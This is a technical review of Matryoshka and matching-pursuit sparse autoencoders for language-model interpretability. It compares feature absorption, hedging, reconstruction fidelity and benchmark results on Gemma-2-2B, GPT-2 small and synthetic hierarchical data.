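On GPT-2 small, however, matching pursuit produces more absorption than even a flat TopK SAE. The two-feature example suggests why. Suppose the dictionary contains the parent feature $f_1$ and a unit vector along $f_1+f_2$. When both features are present, the second latent has the larger dot product, 1.41 against 1, and one step reconstructs the token perfectly. When only the parent is present, $f_1$ has the larger dot product, 1 against 0.71. A flat SAE must learn a special encoder direction to switch off the parent latent, but matching pursuit does this automatically.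 Absorption gives no advantage if there are enough steps for every feature, which may be why the toy SAE avoided it, but a language model probably has more active features than the SAE has steps.

The high similarity between latents is harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues found that latents across the whole dictionary overlapped more than in other SAEs, but the latents selected for any one input overlapped less. Some similar latents may therefore be alternatives that seldom fire together, which a score based on the whole dictionary would count as redundant.

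Tests on synthetic data show more clearly that the good reconstruction of matching-pursuit SAEs can be misleading. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the dimension of the activations from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most SAEs explained less variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their latents matched the true features less well. They apparently reduced the error by using accidental overlaps between directions. One practical advantage was that none of their latents died in any of the tests.

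In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 32,768 latents and 300 million tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the SAEs again reconstructed well but scored poorly on SAEBench. The method is also slow, because each step depends on the one before. A simple implementation compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step, so encoding with 40 active latents takes about 40 times as much computation as in an ordinary SAE.

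This may be worth the drawbacks for someone who needs an accurate reconstruction. It does not repair the early latents, because without nested losses there is no small prefix to hold the general features.

### Tests on the early latents

Most of these experiments report scores for a whole SAE, which can improve even if the early latents do not.

| Repair | Evidence about early latents | Evidence about the whole SAE |
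|---|---|---|
| Snap loss | child components disappeared in a toy prefix of three latents | no clear change on Gemma-2-2B |
| Auxiliary loss for each prefix | none reported separately | fewer dead latents and better scores on synthetic data |
| Attribution-guided distillation | the selected latents stay in use after retraining | better absorption and RAVEL on Gemma-2-2B |
| Tree SAE | none reported separately | better reconstruction on GPT-2 small |
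| Matching-pursuit SAE | no early latents | better reconstruction, worse interpretability on GPT-2 small |

Overall scores can also miss hedging because many of them depend on when a latent fires. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which the AI system Claude searched for better SAE designs on synthetic data. The resulting latents detected the true features very accurately, but a reader pointed out that their decoder directions still differed substantially from the true ones and asked whether hedging was the cause. Hedging is a plausible cause because the SAEs had fewer latents than the data had features.

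An experimenter could test all the nested designs directly on the synthetic data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use. The true directions and the parent of each feature are known in that data, so the experimenter could measure how much of each child feature the first 128 latents contain, with and without a given repair, at the same L0.

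## Do the interpretability gains justify the lost fidelity?

The interpretability gains usually justify losing about two points of variance explained when the goal is to find or remove a concept, but often don't when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. It is unclear whether they justify the loss for someone who reads the early latents as pure general concepts, because the scores on which nested SAEs do better hardly test those latents.

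### Gains on Gemma-2-2B

The largest gain is in absorption. On the first-letter task at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK split each letter across three. At the same L0, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

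Matryoshka SAE latents also share less information. In a flat SAE, the decoder directions for "comma", "period" and "question mark" may all include the direction for "punctuation". Bussmann and colleagues looked for such overlap by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. It had a quarter as many latents and used about four of them per direction, so it could reconstruct the directions well only if many of them shared components. For the largest dictionaries, it explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. The overlap grew with dictionary size in BatchTopK SAEs and stayed roughly constant in Matryoshka SAEs.

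The Matryoshka SAEs beat all six flat architectures on both tests of concept removal, SCR and TPP. The TPP result is the cleaner evidence, since hedging might raise an SCR score. In sparse probing, the Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and every other architecture at low L0s.

Bussmann and colleagues tested 1,000 latents and found that Matryoshka SAEs scored about the same as BatchTopK SAEs on automated interpretability. A latent for "female words except Lily" is still easy to describe, and a test on a few samples of text will seldom show that Lily is excluded. An SAE's individual latents can therefore score well even when the SAE lacks the general concept its user wanted.

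The average also counts every latent equally, although some matter far more than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a latent's *dominance* as its share of the total activation on a token. They found that the most dominant latents were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest across hundreds of SAEs of several kinds. The ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on a token, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

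This matters for Matryoshka SAEs because most of the latents active on a token are early ones. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 latents are only 3% of the dictionary, so an even sample of 1,000 would include about 31 of them. A score that matches BatchTopK's is therefore little evidence about the latents a user meets most often. The progressive-coding study is somewhat reassuring because the latents in its smallest prefix were the easiest to explain, but that prefix was much larger, with 16,384 latents.

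### Larger dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues also compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging each score over L0s of 40, 80 and 160. As the dictionaries grew, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while the flat SAEs often got worse.

A user who is worried about absorption would probably not train a flat SAE with 65,536 latents, so they should compare the Matryoshka SAE with a smaller flat SAE, which also loses fidelity. In the 2026 measurements on Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 both recovered 0.987 of the loss at an L0 of 80 and 0.992 at an L0 of 160. The user gets four times as many latents with no measurable drop in downstream accuracy compared with the smaller flat SAE.

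Google DeepMind adopted nesting for its Gemma Scope 2 release in December 2025 and says it yields more useful concepts. The choice is some evidence that the gains justify the lost fidelity, because the company had already released a large suite of SAEs without nesting. But comparing the two suites cannot show how much nesting improved the concepts or reduced fidelity, because the first suite covers Gemma 2 and the second covers Gemma 3.

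### What the first-letter test covers

First letters make a convenient test because anyone can check which letter a word begins with. They are also close to ideal for a Matryoshka SAE, because nesting protects a parent latent best when its children are in later groups. If all letters were equally common, each would begin one word in 26, whereas an average latent in the smallest prefix of the 36,864-latent SAE fires only about once every 105 tokens. A letter is therefore frequent enough to be among the early latents, while latents for single words such as "short" will mostly come later.

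A rarer parent feature, such as "dog breed", might end up in the same group as its children, where nesting does nothing to prevent absorption between them. In the main experiment, the outermost group holds more than half of the dictionary, and absorption within it should be about as common as in a flat SAE. The rate of 0.05 is therefore a fair estimate for frequent, general features, but probably too low for the dictionary as a whole. Measuring absorption on a hierarchy of rarer concepts, such as animals, dogs and breeds, would settle this.

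Some evidence comes from features that concern meaning. In the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a latent for female words that still fired on "Lily" and "Sue", even though it also had separate latents for the two names. This is a single example, and female words are very frequent in children's stories. The concept-removal tests are broader and cover professions, gender and other topics, so the evidence for nesting's advantage is not limited to spelling.

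### Synthetic data with a hierarchy

Nobody can check a language model's latents against its true features, but synthetic data allow this. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each activation as a sum of known feature directions $d_i$ with random strengths $c_i$, plus a constant:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

There are 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are present at a time. Their base probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%. Two thirds of the features (10,880) form 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child occurs only with its parent and never alongside a sibling, and it is stronger when its parent is stronger. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set.

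The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a language model is always narrower than the number of features it is meant to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs of each kind at each L0 and scored them in two main ways. For the matching score, they pair latents one to one with true features and average the cosine similarity of each pair. For the probing score, they treat each latent as a detector for the feature that it resembles most and calculate

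$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best matching and probing scores despite explaining relatively little variance. Their $F_1$ peaked at about 0.88. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained relatively more variance but had poor matching and probing scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same ranking when they changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features or the depth of the trees. But when feature strengths varied widely, the old L1 design matched the true directions best, and they could not explain why.

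Variance explained is a poor guide for choosing between SAEs. When stronger correlations between features let SAEs explain more variance, their probing scores fell slightly. Reconstruction still matters, because the latents cannot explain whatever it leaves out.

An $F_1$ of 0.88 is also well short of perfect. If precision and recall were equal, a latent would miss 12% of its feature's occurrences, and 12% of its firings would be false positives. Nesting narrows the gap between SAEs and supervised probes but does not close it. The probes, simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the true labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

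### How far the synthetic result carries over

The synthetic-data result agrees with SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs also do well on latent quality and less well on reconstruction. This agreement is reassuring because SAEBench scores are noisy, while results on the synthetic data mostly varied too little between runs to see on a graph.

Still, the synthetic features are single directions by construction, and some concepts in a language model may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how much of a hierarchy they form. They present the benchmark as a minimum test, because a design that fails under such favourable conditions is very unlikely to work on a real model. Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence about how a design will perform on a real model. The trees also suit a Matryoshka SAE unusually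 well, because each child has only one parent and parents are more frequent than their children.

We also can't tell from these scores whether the early latents are distorted, because the scores are averaged over the whole dictionary and the smallest prefix has only 128 of the 4,096 latents. If hedging tilted all 128 by 17 degrees, as in the two-feature example, each would lose about 0.044 in cosine similarity, but the average would fall by only about 0.001.

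### Data without a hierarchy

The advantage disappears on synthetic features that have no hierarchy. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from features that occur independently, with about 60 present at a time. They measured how closely each SAE's decoder directions matched the true feature directions, again by pairing them one to one.

| True features | Frequencies | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
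|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | equal | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 3,072 | very unequal | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6,144 | equal | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 6,144 | very unequal | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The Matryoshka SAE did worse in every row, and the gap was largest when all features were equally common. This is probably because there is then no reason to put one feature in the small prefixes rather than another. The extra losses still train the early latents to reconstruct as much as they can alone, which moves them away from the directions that suit the full dictionary. When some features are more common than others, the SAE can put the common ones in the early latents, and the gap narrows.

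The two sets of synthetic data suggest that nesting helps to the extent that features form hierarchies. But the sets also differ in other ways, including the width of the SAE relative to the number of features, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as running SynthSAEBench with its trees removed.

Language models trained only on chess or Othello games offer another case with known features, because researchers can check an SAE's latents against the state of the board. One score measures how well the latents reveal the position, and the other how well they match a list of predefined board features. Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference between Matryoshka SAEs and the ReLU, P-Annealing, Gated and TopK designs. On the chess model, the Matryoshka SAEs were level with the others up to an L0 of about 150 and slightly worse above it.

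They suggest that high L0s are unrepresentative here, because the chess model has only 512 dimensions. An L0 of 150 is 29% of that, while the highest L0 in the Gemma-2-2B experiment, 320, is 14% of the model's 2,304 dimensions. This may explain the decline at high L0s, but not the lack of an advantage at low ones. Perhaps nesting has little to protect here, because many board features are not specific cases of more general ones. Whether a knight stands on one square, for example, implies almost nothing about most other squares. Language is more hierarchical, and the high absorption rate of flat SAEs on Gemma-2-2B is direct evidence of this. The board-game result should worry anyone who wants to use the method on models of very different data.

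### Agreement between training runs

Choi and colleagues also trained SAEs on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two small language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. Their results initially appear to count against nesting. On CLIP, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 32, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs both explained 93% of the variance, but the Matryoshka SAE scored lower on two of the other measures, with 0.29 against 0.42 on one and 0.20 against 0.34 on the other.

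Both measures describe how similar two SAEs are when they differ only in their random seed, and neither concerns interpretability. The first is the cosine similarity between matched decoder directions, and the second is the correlation between the activations of matched latents. The table averages both over three dictionary sizes and three L0s. It also reports a separate probing test that uses the five most relevant latents, on SAEs with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128.

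| Model | Decoder similarity, BatchTopK | Decoder similarity, Matryoshka | Activation correlation, BatchTopK | Activation correlation, Matryoshka | Probing, BatchTopK | Probing, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

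(The probing scores for vision and language use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.)

The lower consistency is a drawback because fewer labels carry over from one SAE to the next. It might also mean the latents match the true features less closely, since on the synthetic data, SAEs that agreed more between runs also tended to recover the true features better. The correlation was 0.90 for decoder directions and 0.99 for activations.

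But those data had no hierarchy. When features form a hierarchy, runs can agree because they share the same error. If every flat SAE absorbs "starts with S" into "short" in the same way, the runs will agree on a distorted latent. Runs can also disagree even when their latents are fairly accurate. Two directions with a cosine similarity of $s$ can both have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$ with the same true feature. For Pythia-160M, this limit is 0.90 for the Matryoshka SAEs and 0.94 for BatchTopK. The runs therefore cannot all be right, but the two limits are close.

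The probing results are harder to dismiss. BatchTopK did better than the Matryoshka SAEs on all four models with five latents, and also with one latent, although on the language models the difference was only 0.01. Bussmann and colleagues had found the opposite on Gemma-2-2B. One possible reason is that absorption gets worse as a flat SAE grows, so it may have hurt their flat SAEs more, which had 65,536 latents. Another is that the L0 was high for the four small models, at a sixth of their 768 dimensions. Whatever the cause, nesting can't be assumed to improve probing on every model and at every size.

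### Probing and concept removal

For a user who has labelled examples of a concept, training a classifier on the activations is usually better than using an SAE, as the difference between 0.88 and 0.974 suggests. SAEs are more useful when there are no labels, or when the user does not know in advance which concepts to look for. The user then reads latents and never runs the model on a reconstruction, so losing two points of variance explained matters little unless the concept lies in the part that the SAE misses. A gap in a general latent would do more harm than that loss. A user mainly interested in probing could also try a loss multiplier of about 0.75.

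Removing a concept depends even less on fidelity. To switch off latent $i$, the user can subtract its contribution from the original activations:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is now the latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ does not appear in this formula, so the error of the full dictionary never reaches the model. The result depends entirely on whether $f_i$ fires in the right places and $d_i$ points in the right direction.

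Absorption interferes with the first of these, and hedging with the second. Switching off a flat SAE's "female" latent would remove nothing on "Lily", because the latent does not fire there. A hedging latent does fire, but switching it off removes too much. In the two-feature example, switching off the tilted parent latent on a token with the parent alone leaves $0.08f_1 - 0.28f_2$. This removes nearly all of the parent, but also subtracts some of the child, which was never present. The TPP results suggest that on balance nesting still makes removal more precise, at least for the concepts in that test.

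### Circuit analysis

In circuit analysis, researchers try to trace which latents at one layer cause which effects later in the model. Fidelity matters directly when they replace the activations with reconstructions, because every error passes on to the later layers. The best flat designs recover more of the model's loss than Matryoshka SAEs do below an L0 of 100. Bussmann and colleagues themselves warn that the trade-off may be a problem for applications that need precise reconstruction.

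Researchers can keep the model's behaviour exactly the same by adding the SAE's error back as a separate term, but that term is unexplained. It is only slightly larger for the Matryoshka SAE, and the flat SAE can make circuits misleading. When the flat SAE's "short" latent has absorbed "starts with S", a spelling circuit will contain a latent for that one word instead of a general latent for the letter. The same computation on a different word would then appear as a different circuit.

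A flat SAE is safer if the replaced model has to behave like the original. If the researcher wants a description of the circuit that holds across many inputs, a Matryoshka SAE may give a better one despite its larger error, but none of these studies compared the two on circuits. Raising the L0 of a Matryoshka SAE recovers some of the fidelity but leaves more latents to read on each token.

### Reading the early latents

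Hedging matters most when a user treats an early latent as a pure general concept, and the scores on which nested autoencoders do better can easily miss it. Bussmann and colleagues also caution that their evaluation relies heavily on automated scores, which may not capture how useful the latents are to someone studying them by hand.

Such a user can label a latent using text sampled from across its whole range of activations, instead of only the strongest ones. The sample then includes cases where the parent occurs alone, which keeps the label from being too specific. This does not change the decoder direction, so it does not help with steering.
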